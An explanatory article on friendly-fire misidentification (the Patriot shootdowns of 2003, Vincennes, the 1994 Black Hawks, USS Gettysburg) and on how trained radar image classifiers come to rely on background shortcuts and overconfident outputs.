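The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to review how Patriot had performed. The full report is classified, but the board published a short summary (Defense Science Board, 2005). It called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused any damage or deaths.

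The panel identified three weaknesses behind the friendly fire. First, Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had had it properly fixed. Silence was therefore an unreliable sign of a missile, though the computer used it as one. Second, air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's software, displays and procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war the crews were fighting.

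During the 30 days of major combat, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Up to 60 batteries were in the field, and the panel estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, which would look very good in a test report. But hostile targets were so rare that there were only eleven engagements in all, and 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. (Ding counts the F-16 as well and gets 25%, although Patriot didn't fire at it.) These figures leave out friendly aircraft that the computer misclassified but the crew didn't fire on, so the system's own false-alarm rate was probably higher than one in 20,000.

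For the Tornado, the base rate may have been even lower. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson's list of what Iraq had fired at coalition forces and Kuwait: two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and one cruise missile. The list includes no anti-radiation missiles. The crew that shot down the Tornado couldn't have known this in the first days of the war, but the people who set the criteria could at least have asked how likely Iraq was to use such a weapon.

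A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the panel's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. This is probably true in the Tornado's case, since the computer correctly applied its criteria to an aircraft that met them. That is a good reason to examine the design.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the trouble had started long before the operators sat down at the screen.

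Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind, where the computer is far more likely to misidentify something. Early studies by Hawley and his colleagues suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

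The Gulf War of 1991 changed this attitude. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation concluded the next year that it had shot down no more than four of 47. Hawley argues that by then the Army had become complacent and kept trusting the automatic mode even though the evidence no longer supported it.

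Operational tests also showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Scharre writes that in training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. Hawley found that developers did not fully correct these problems in later software and that crew training never covered the warnings. Meanwhile, the Army cut operator training and put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews practised fixed routines until they performed them well, which made them feel ready for combat but gave them little practice in questioning what the screen showed.

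On this account, the crews did what the Army had taught them. Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. He doesn't think telling operators to be more vigilant would fix it, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over in seconds. He had warned of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq. Two accidents are a weak test of a prediction, but the failures Hawley described match those that the British board and the Defense Science Board found separately.

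Ding traces the problem further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon wrote detailed requirements first and let soldiers try the system only near the end, when changing its basic design was too expensive. He doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the computer.

This argument seems stronger for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. White's death followed a false track that two batteries and a command centre had accepted, and even an expert might have believed it. The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the operators had waited. Waiting required no new information, but the operators had to know that the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and the Army could have taught them that.

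### The case for the crews

Nobody has shown that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado broke any rule. They had a minute to act, at night, on a warning that a missile was about to hit them, and they had no direct link to anyone who could have told them the warning was wrong. The Army had told them to trust their computer and had given them rules that allowed them to fire.

The danger from missiles was also real. Besides the nine that Patriot destroyed, Iraq fired six that crews left alone because of where the computer predicted they would land. Commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted to intercept missiles as high as possible. The Army also knew how deadly a miss could be. In 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software stopped it from intercepting the missile. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation,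 told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in 2003, and he worried that overreacting to the friendly fire would slow future operations.

This is a good defence of Patriot's readiness to fire at ballistic missiles, so it partly excuses the loss of the F/A-18. It does much less to excuse the loss of the Tornado, because the computer used separate criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, and the Army could have narrowed those without letting any ballistic missiles through. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought that operators could have had more say in the decision without slowing it much, and that commanders should have told them which friendly aircraft to expect overhead.

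After White's death, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, although Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot would have needed to intercept.

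## Why do warships and fighter pilots misidentify aircraft?

Patriot's computer put the wrong label on the Tornado, and the crew believed it. Fifteen years earlier, the computers aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly recorded an airliner's height, speed and transponder code, but the crew became convinced it was a fighter descending towards their ship.

### What *Vincennes* recorded and what its crew believed

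On 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, learned of a possible air threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded its radar data, IFF data and operators' button presses second by second, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could check the crew's testimony against the tapes. His findings form the core of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

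| Feature | What the recordings showed | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft both use, for the whole flight | Mode 2, code 1100, which the Navy linked to Iran's F-14 fighters |
| Height | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent; several crew members remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots in the last minute | 445 knots |
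| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Off the centre line and moving into an attack position |

The wrong transponder code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft selected Flight 655 on his screen as it left the runway, but his IFF terminal didn't follow it and kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Bandar Abbas served both civil and military flights, and atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query, and that the sailor attributed its reply, a Mode 2 signal that the ship never received again, to the airliner. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the ship's large display.

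Two checks might have exposed the mistake. The airliner was sending its own Mode 3 code, but the officer in charge of air defence still accepted the military code because, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Iranian military aircraft were known to send both modes. He also had a sailor look for the flight in the airline timetable, but the sailor found nothing, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

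The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who called out the aircraft's range and height gave correct figures until it was about 15 nautical miles away. He then reported a descent, although his console must have shown a climb. Fogarty thought he might have called out only the range, which his listeners took for the height, or mixed up the two numbers. Three others supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wasn't sure they had reached that conclusion independently. Some of them may have reached it only after the launch. One supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's true height as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

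A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested to Fogarty that the sailor was so sure he was watching an F-14 attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". This is plausible, but they arrived after the hearings had closed, and their explanation would fit almost any misreading by a person under stress. Fogarty wrote only that such distortion may have played a major role.

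The misreading caused harm because nobody checked it. Rogers's large screens couldn't display altitude in real time, so he relied on his air-warfare adviser, who passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the read-out in front of him. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Another officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

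For a while, the official account matched the crew's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor.

### Whether the errors mattered

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed, arguing that no single error was critical because Rogers had enough reason to fire without the errors. The aircraft had left an airfield that Iran's military used and was heading straight for the ship. It gave off no radar signal that would identify it and didn't answer repeated warnings. Without the F-14 label, Crowe wrote, the crew would still have listed it as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

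Crowe's argument defends Rogers well but undermines the criteria Rogers was using, because an innocent airliner would have shown all the same signs. *Vincennes* had manoeuvred to within a mile of the airway's centre line, so flights to Dubai would head towards it. Fogarty's team thought the ship was unlikely to detect an Airbus's weather radar while the aircraft was climbing. The pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers and may not have heard the warnings. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that only one of them, which the frigate USS *Sides* sent 40 seconds before the launch, was clearly meant for him. By contrast, an Iranian military patrol plane had answered a warning that morning and promised to stay away.

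Each of these signs therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and adding more of them did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner. The list looked convincing because crews started by assuming the aircraft was hostile. Local orders required them to label every track that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", in a region with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Crist said he would have those orders corrected.

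The captain of *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat after considering its path, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's ability to attack ships and what earlier flights had done. He didn't have to settle whether it was an airliner, because even an F-14 seemed unlikely to attack. His decision was easier than Rogers's, since the aircraft wasn't flying towards his ship. Rogers also considered the lack of radar emissions. It made him hold his fire at 20 nautical miles, when he already had permission to shoot, but he later included it among his reasons for judging the aircraft hostile, reasoning that an F-14 can attack with its radar off.

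Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. But Aegis couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter, so this doesn't mean the machine should have made the decision. Its radar operators couldn't judge an aircraft's size, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. An automatic version would have had the right altitude but the same orders to assume an aircraft was hostile.

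### Which cues naval officers weigh

The *Stark* and *Vincennes* disasters led the US Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which designed and tested displays for commanders. Experienced officers found its method of ranking threats too simple, so researchers began further studies of how officers judge threats in practice. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarised the results. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships.

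They drew on 18 cues in all, but typically used six to 13 to assess any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order, the aircraft's origin, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an airway and its radar emissions.

The participants seemed to begin by guessing the type of aircraft rather than by adding up the evidence. This guess, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template, determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched templates when the data conflicted with their current one. A surprising value for one of the six main cues could change how threatening an aircraft seemed, but participants fitted it into their existing template and explained it in only about 36% of cases.

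This fits the *Vincennes* case fairly well. The three most important cues all pointed to an F-14 early in the flight. The aircraft came from Iran, the crew thought it was sending a military code, and intelligence officers had warned of a possible attack that weekend and of F-14s newly based at Bandar Abbas. On this account, a correct altitude reading might have lowered the crew's estimate of the threat without making them reconsider what the aircraft was.

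Keeping a template is reasonable when the first evidence for it was strong, because one odd reading may be wrong. The danger is holding on to it just as firmly when the first evidence was a single unexplained signal. The studies can't show how much worse this tendency becomes with guns firing and people shouting.

The researchers turned their findings into a program that rates each aircraft from 1 to 7. Near a coast, for instance, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, which Liebhaber and Feher regard as a successful validation. This is good evidence that the program judges aircraft much as officers do, but weaker evidence that its ratings are right, because a program that copies officers' weights may also copy their mistakes.

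Liebhaber and Feher's design for a display may be more useful. It lists every cue in the order officers prefer, with bars on one side for evidence that raises the threat rating and on the other for evidence that lowers it. On *Vincennes*, such a display could have shown the adviser the airliner's climb as evidence against an attack. They had not yet tested how well people could use it.

### Two helicopters in an area that should have been empty

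A flight plan, like a radio signal, can create a false expectation. On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots flew into the no-fly zone over northern Iraq to search it for hostile aircraft. No other aircraft was supposed to enter before fighters had searched the zone, but two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were already inside, carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind attack helicopters and shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviews the Air Force's investigation.

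The pilots found the helicopters on radar and said they had tried to identify them electronically without success. They twice reported unknown contacts to an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directed the flights. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area and had access to electronic data showing friendly aircraft near the contacts, but they didn't tell the pilots. The helicopter crews couldn't hear these exchanges because they were on a different radio frequency.

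The rules then required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. Each made a single pass, and the president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that they were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at such speeds, heights and distances. This left them to judge by shape. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on side-mounted wings, where a Hind carries weapons, and the pilots said they didn't recognise the difference. The lead pilot called them Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman hadn't been able to identify them but didn't say so, and the lead pilot fired.

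As with the T-72 tank, the helicopters' type alone didn't show whose side they were on. The pilots could infer "Iraqi" from "Hind" only because they didn't expect friendly helicopters there. The visual check was supposed to provide independent evidence after the electronic check failed, but expectations can easily influence what someone sees in a quick look at a vague shape. Within 24 hours, commanders started adding helicopter flight times to the daily flight orders.

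Nobody has fully explained why the IFF check failed. The president of the accident board blamed the Black Hawk crews for using the wrong code. GAO found that he was mistaken, because the fighter pilots' account of their settings implied that some of their queries should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters were using. A later Air Force analysis couldn't determine why none came.

Rogers had only minutes to protect his ship, but officials from the operation told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat to the F-15s or to the aircraft following them. They also said the airspace rules were meant to slow such encounters down. The rules required pilots to report an unknown aircraft to a command team aboard the AWACS, which could order them to break off, but these pilots didn't report to that team. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the team's order to abandon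 an intercept.

One official suggested that rivalry with F-16 pilots may have made the F-15 pilots hurry, but this is only an opinion, and the official's organisation was being criticised for its own planning. The accident board traced the chain of causes back to the task force's unclear guidance and its failure to coordinate Army helicopters with Air Force flights. Still, the case is good evidence that people can misidentify an aircraft even when no deadline forces them to decide.

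### The jets that *Gettysburg* took for missiles

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Navy released a heavily redacted report on the incident in December 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group.

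The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had broken down repeatedly. Air Force Times reports that it failed again that evening for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the launches. The IFF system had several intermittent faults and sometimes displayed outdated returns. *Gettysburg* had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

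The people on watch knew much less about these faults than the ship's records showed. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning (The Washington Times, 2025). They also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

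Given that belief, the operators reasonably suspected tracks without a friendly label. But the IFF system was faulty, so a missing label was weak evidence of a threat, and nobody had told them about the fault.

The strike group also faced a real threat. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official who said that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. A jet returning to its carrier flies towards the ships, as an anti-ship missile does, so its direction did not help distinguish the two.

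The first missile destroyed a Super Hornet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missed another jet by one or two plane lengths. *Gettysburg*'s crew targeted a third jet but didn't fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

The investigators concluded that *Gettysburg*'s captain was wrong to fire, given the "totality of information" he had. They found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025.

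This is a stricter test than Fogarty applied in 1988. He judged Rogers by the information that had reached Rogers and found that he had acted prudently, though consoles all around him showed the correct altitude. The *Gettysburg* investigators asked what the ship's captain could have known, and held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with both his equipment and his crew. Rogers would have been judged more harshly by that standard. The stricter test is probably better for finding out what to fix, but it can be unfair to a captain who has seconds to act and can't look at every screen. The investigators partly conceded this when they wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond the *Gettysburg* captain's control, had constrained him.

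Rogers's adviser on *Vincennes* relied on his colleagues and ignored accurate data, whereas the crew of *Gettysburg* relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Telling crews to trust their instruments more would have helped on *Vincennes* but might have made things worse on *Gettysburg*, so crews need a way to know whether their instruments are working.

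Better planning could have made up for some of the faults. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air defence, yet it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis. The air-defence plan did not reach every unit. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders sent some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain. A crew with an accurate list of friendly aircraft still in the air would have had reason to doubt that the unknown tracks were missiles, even with IFF and Link 16 out of order.

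The U.S. Navy also lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that sailors didn't speak up strongly enough against a mistake. The officer on *Vincennes* did call out that the aircraft might be commercial, but this didn't prevent the attack, so a warning probably works only if it makes someone stop and check.

### The aircraft lost in 2026

Friendly fire has destroyed more American jets since then. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. In *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, Slayton (2026) counts all three as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause.

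On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman, and was rescued in good condition. Iranian forces had earlier launched drones and missiles towards commercial ships and American forces in the area. Two days after the ejection, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. Central Command hasn't explained what the other aircraft's crew thought they were targeting or what evidence they had, and its full investigation is still under way.

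## How do trained classifiers come to rely on the wrong features?

The crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* knew which signs they were looking for, such as a descent or a friendly label, even when they misread them. A trained classifier has no such list and can learn to rely on anything in its training pictures that predicts their labels, such as the grass in pictures of tanks.

### Why training rewards any cue that works

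Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. A network multiplies and adds the brightness values in a picture, over many stages, to produce a score for each class. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are useless at first. During training, a program compares the network's scores with the correct labels, calculates a single number for how wrong the scores were, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that number smaller. It repeats this many thousands of times.

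The error doesn't depend on which part of the picture the classifier used. If the shape of a turret and the texture of the mud beside it reduce the error equally, training reinforces both equally. A person who labels a picture "T-72" means the tank, but the label is attached to the whole picture and doesn't mark which part is the tank.

Suppose developers train a program to tell tanks from lorries, using equal numbers of images of each. Most of the tanks are on sand and most of the lorries are on grass, so classifying by the ground is right 95% of the time. Classifying by the vehicle's outline, which is often blurred, is right 85% of the time. If the program can use only one cue, training favours the ground because it produces fewer errors. If an army then uses the program where both vehicles are equally likely to be on either surface, the ground no longer carries any information about the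 vehicle. Accuracy falls to 50%, whereas classifying by the outline would still have been right 85% of the time.

Real networks can combine many cues, but this doesn't always help. The ground has a likelihood ratio of 19 (95 ÷ 5) and the outline has one of about 5.7 (85 ÷ 15). If the two cues go wrong independently, a program that weighs them correctly will follow the ground whenever they disagree. It will therefore give the same answers as the program that uses only the ground, and do just as badly in the new place. If it could also tell a sharp outline from a blurred one, a very sharp outline might outweigh the ground, so a real network's accuracy in the new place will often be between 50% and 85%.

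The ground in this example is a shortcut, and researchers call the process shortcut learning. An ordinary test won't reveal it if the test pictures come from the same places as the training pictures, because the shortcut works there too.

### The grass in the MSTAR pictures

The best evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud. In these pictures, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it, surrounded by speckled ground that radar engineers call clutter.

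For three decades, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures that US military researchers and Sandia National Laboratory made in 1995 and 1996. More than half of studies in the field still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The standard test has ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. Networks train on pictures taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal, then take the test on pictures taken at 15° over similar ground, and they now score about 99%.

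Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces early doubts about these scores to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods did well because the training and test pictures shared the same background clutter. They warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it still named the right vehicle more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

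A network may rely on the ground around a vehicle even when the vehicle is visible. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested this by blacking out parts of the test pictures for a network that had scored 98%. Its score fell to 27% with the vehicles blacked out, and to 33% with the ground blacked out but the vehicles and their shadows left in place.

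The results differed greatly between vehicles. From the vehicle alone, the network recognised the ZSU anti-aircraft gun 99% of the time but the BTR-70 personnel carrier only 6% of the time. From the ground alone, it recognised the BTR-70 in 70% of cases. It also labelled 97% of ZIL lorries correctly from the ground alone, though Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may have defaulted to "ZIL" when the evidence was poor. The network had never trained on pictures with black patches, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar patches rather than the missing information.

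In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured the ground's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. They recorded the network's score for the correct class with every combination of the vehicle, its shadow and the ground present, and averaged how much each one added. Across eight networks, the ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the credit. The networks at the two ends of that range scored 97% and 98% on the ordinary test, so a network's test score is almost no guide to how heavily it depends on the ground.

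Li and colleagues investigated why the networks relied on the ground around the vehicles. The vehicles in the MSTAR radar images stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of plants all change a radar echo. The researchers found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground varied between classes, and that this variation was similar in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, the ground contributed less to the networks' classifications, but networks with many weights still used its texture. They compare the problem to a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

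Another cause may be where each vehicle stood. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles text and images, and it recognised fine details of MSTAR targets with 98% accuracy. Three of their 11 target types were recorded at Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and eight at Eglin Air Force Base in 1996, and they warn that this may skew their results. A program that could only tell the two bases apart, and then guessed among the types from that base, would be right about 18% of the time instead of 9%. To do much better from the ground alone, it would have to detect finer differences in the ground. Shaya notes that the details of the collection that might explain such differences are not public.

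### Removing the vehicle from the picture

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, made the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They used a drone to collect radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. The best of ten networks scored 96.4% when the training and test images came from the same mix of places. When the networks were trained on images from the two open sites and tested on images from the three cluttered ones, they scored between 12.9% and 33.6%.

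Liu and colleagues suspected that the background was interfering. Shaya tested this by covering every vehicle with a square of fixed size, in both the training and test pictures, and training a network on what was left. Another network received only the part of each picture that the square had covered. A third received only a map of the square's position, to check whether the vehicle's position in the picture revealed its type. Each figure below is an average of three training runs.

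| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | – | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, a square covered all of each image except a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. The classifier still identified the correct vehicle nearly three-quarters of the time.

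The background-only scores prove that a shortcut is available, but not that a network given the whole picture uses it, since the vehicle alone also supports a high score. On new scenes, the network trained on whole pictures scored eight points lower than the one trained on vehicles alone, even though the whole picture contains everything in the vehicle-only picture and more. The extra pixels can hardly have hidden the vehicle, so the network had probably learned to rely on the background, which then misled it. The background-only network's scores fit this explanation, at 75.6% on fresh pictures of the scenes it had trained on and 6.9% on new scenes.

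Adding more scenes to the collection evidently didn't remove the shortcut. One likely reason is that the standard ATRNet-STAR test splits the pictures at random into training and test sets. Shaya points out that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates. A network can therefore do well by matching the patch of ground where a vehicle stood to the same patch in a training picture.

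The background is only part of the problem, though. On new scenes, the whole-picture network lost 74 points of accuracy and the vehicle-only network lost 64. Most of the loss must have another cause, such as buildings and trees that hid parts of the vehicles or added their own echoes. However, Shaya's "vehicle only" pictures still contained a lot of ground. Each picture was 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle was 45, so about two thirds of the picture was something else. A tighter crop might have recovered more accuracy.

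Training first on radar pictures did not stop one network, SARATR-X, from relying on the background. Shaya's main network had first trained on ordinary photographs, while SARATR-X first trained on about 180,000 radar pictures by filling in hidden parts. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points higher than Shaya's main network. The two networks scored almost the same on whole pictures. On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with the whole picture and 26.1% with only the vehicle.

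Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than the other network does, but the scores show only that it can extract more from the background when it has nothing else. Removing the background raised its score on new scenes by nine points, compared with eight for the other network, a small difference. Shaya suggests that pretraining SARATR-X to fill in hidden image patches may have taught it to model terrain, but nobody has tested this. Pretraining on radar images did not, however, solve the problem of reliance on the background.

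### A different viewing angle

In an image from a radar pointed 15° below horizontal, a vehicle two metres high has a shadow about 7.5 metres long. At 60° the shadow is little more than a metre long. The brightest points also change, and tall parts of the vehicle shift in the image. A network trained on images from one angle can therefore rely on features that belong to the vehicle but look different from other angles. These features are also shortcuts, because they predict the label only until the aircraft changes height.

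In Liu and colleagues' tests, the most accurate network trained at 15° scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Changing the vehicles' headings reduced accuracy at least as much. Networks trained on vehicles within a 60° range of headings scored between 14.9% and 29% on the other headings.

Shaya measured the effect of the downward angle more carefully by giving every network the same number of training pictures. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% with a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

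Training on more angles didn't help. In a test at 45°, a network trained only on pictures taken at 30° scored 71%, but one trained half on 15° pictures and half on 30° pictures scored 63.9%, because the 15° pictures were less useful. Each type of vehicle had only 230 training pictures, and Shaya didn't test whether more angles would help if there were plenty of pictures from each. But an armed force with a limited number of pictures of an enemy vehicle has much the same problem, and it would do better with pictures from the angle at which its aircraft will fly.

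### Vehicles missing from the library

A real collection of reference pictures will have gaps. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on 30 types of vehicle at both 15° and 60°, and on ten more types at 15° only, then tested the networks at 60°. Shaya rotated the groups so that each of the 40 types was at some point among the ten with no 60° training pictures.

When no vehicle had training pictures at 60°, the networks correctly identified 22.4% of the pictures taken at that angle. When most vehicles had them and a few didn't, accuracy on those few fell to 9%, and the networks labeled 89.5% of their pictures as one of the 30 vehicles in the library. With a gap of 30° between the angles, accuracy on the vehicles without those training pictures fell from 41% to 28.7%, and with a gap of 15° it barely changed.

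So filling most of the library made the remaining gaps more dangerous. Shaya's explanation is that the angle itself had become a cue. In training, every picture that looked like a 60° view showed one of the 30 types, so the networks gave any picture with that look one of those 30 names. A user would have had little warning, because the networks correctly identified 68.6% of the library vehicles at the same angle. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the published results count only the names the networks gave and don't include their scores.

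All 40 vehicles were civilian, and no army has published the same test on its own library. If the effect does carry over, the type of error would depend heavily on which vehicles are missing. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every angle but may have only a few pictures of the enemy's, so the software would tend to miss enemy vehicles by labeling them as friendly. If the library held only military vehicles and the designers had not included a "none of these" option, the software would have to label a bus as a military vehicle, which could cause a false alarm.

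### Confidently wrong

An experimental US Air Force program's confidence was far too high when the sensor's view changed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the program in December 2021. It had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

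These are rough figures from a talk, with no published data behind them. It isn't clear whether the program gave an average confidence of 90% or was highly confident in 90% of cases. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the Air Force can say which of them lowered the accuracy. Simpson blamed the people who chose the training data. His accuracy figure is close to the 26% that Shaya later found with a 45° gap, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence.

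The tank and lorry example shows how a program can give wrong answers with high confidence. When the ground and the outline agree, the program multiplies their likelihood ratios and gets odds of about 108 to 1, or 99% confidence. When they disagree, it follows the ground with 77% confidence. These figures exactly match its accuracy in training. In the new place, the cues agree half the time by chance, so the program's average confidence is 88%, but only half its answers are correct.

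A strict threshold would not protect anyone either. If the crew acted only on answers with at least 90% confidence, they would act only when the two cues agreed, and they would expect to be wrong about 1 time in 100. In the new place they would be wrong 15 times in 100. The program calculates its confidence from how reliable the cues were in training, so it would still show the same confidence in the new place, even though that number would no longer be correct.

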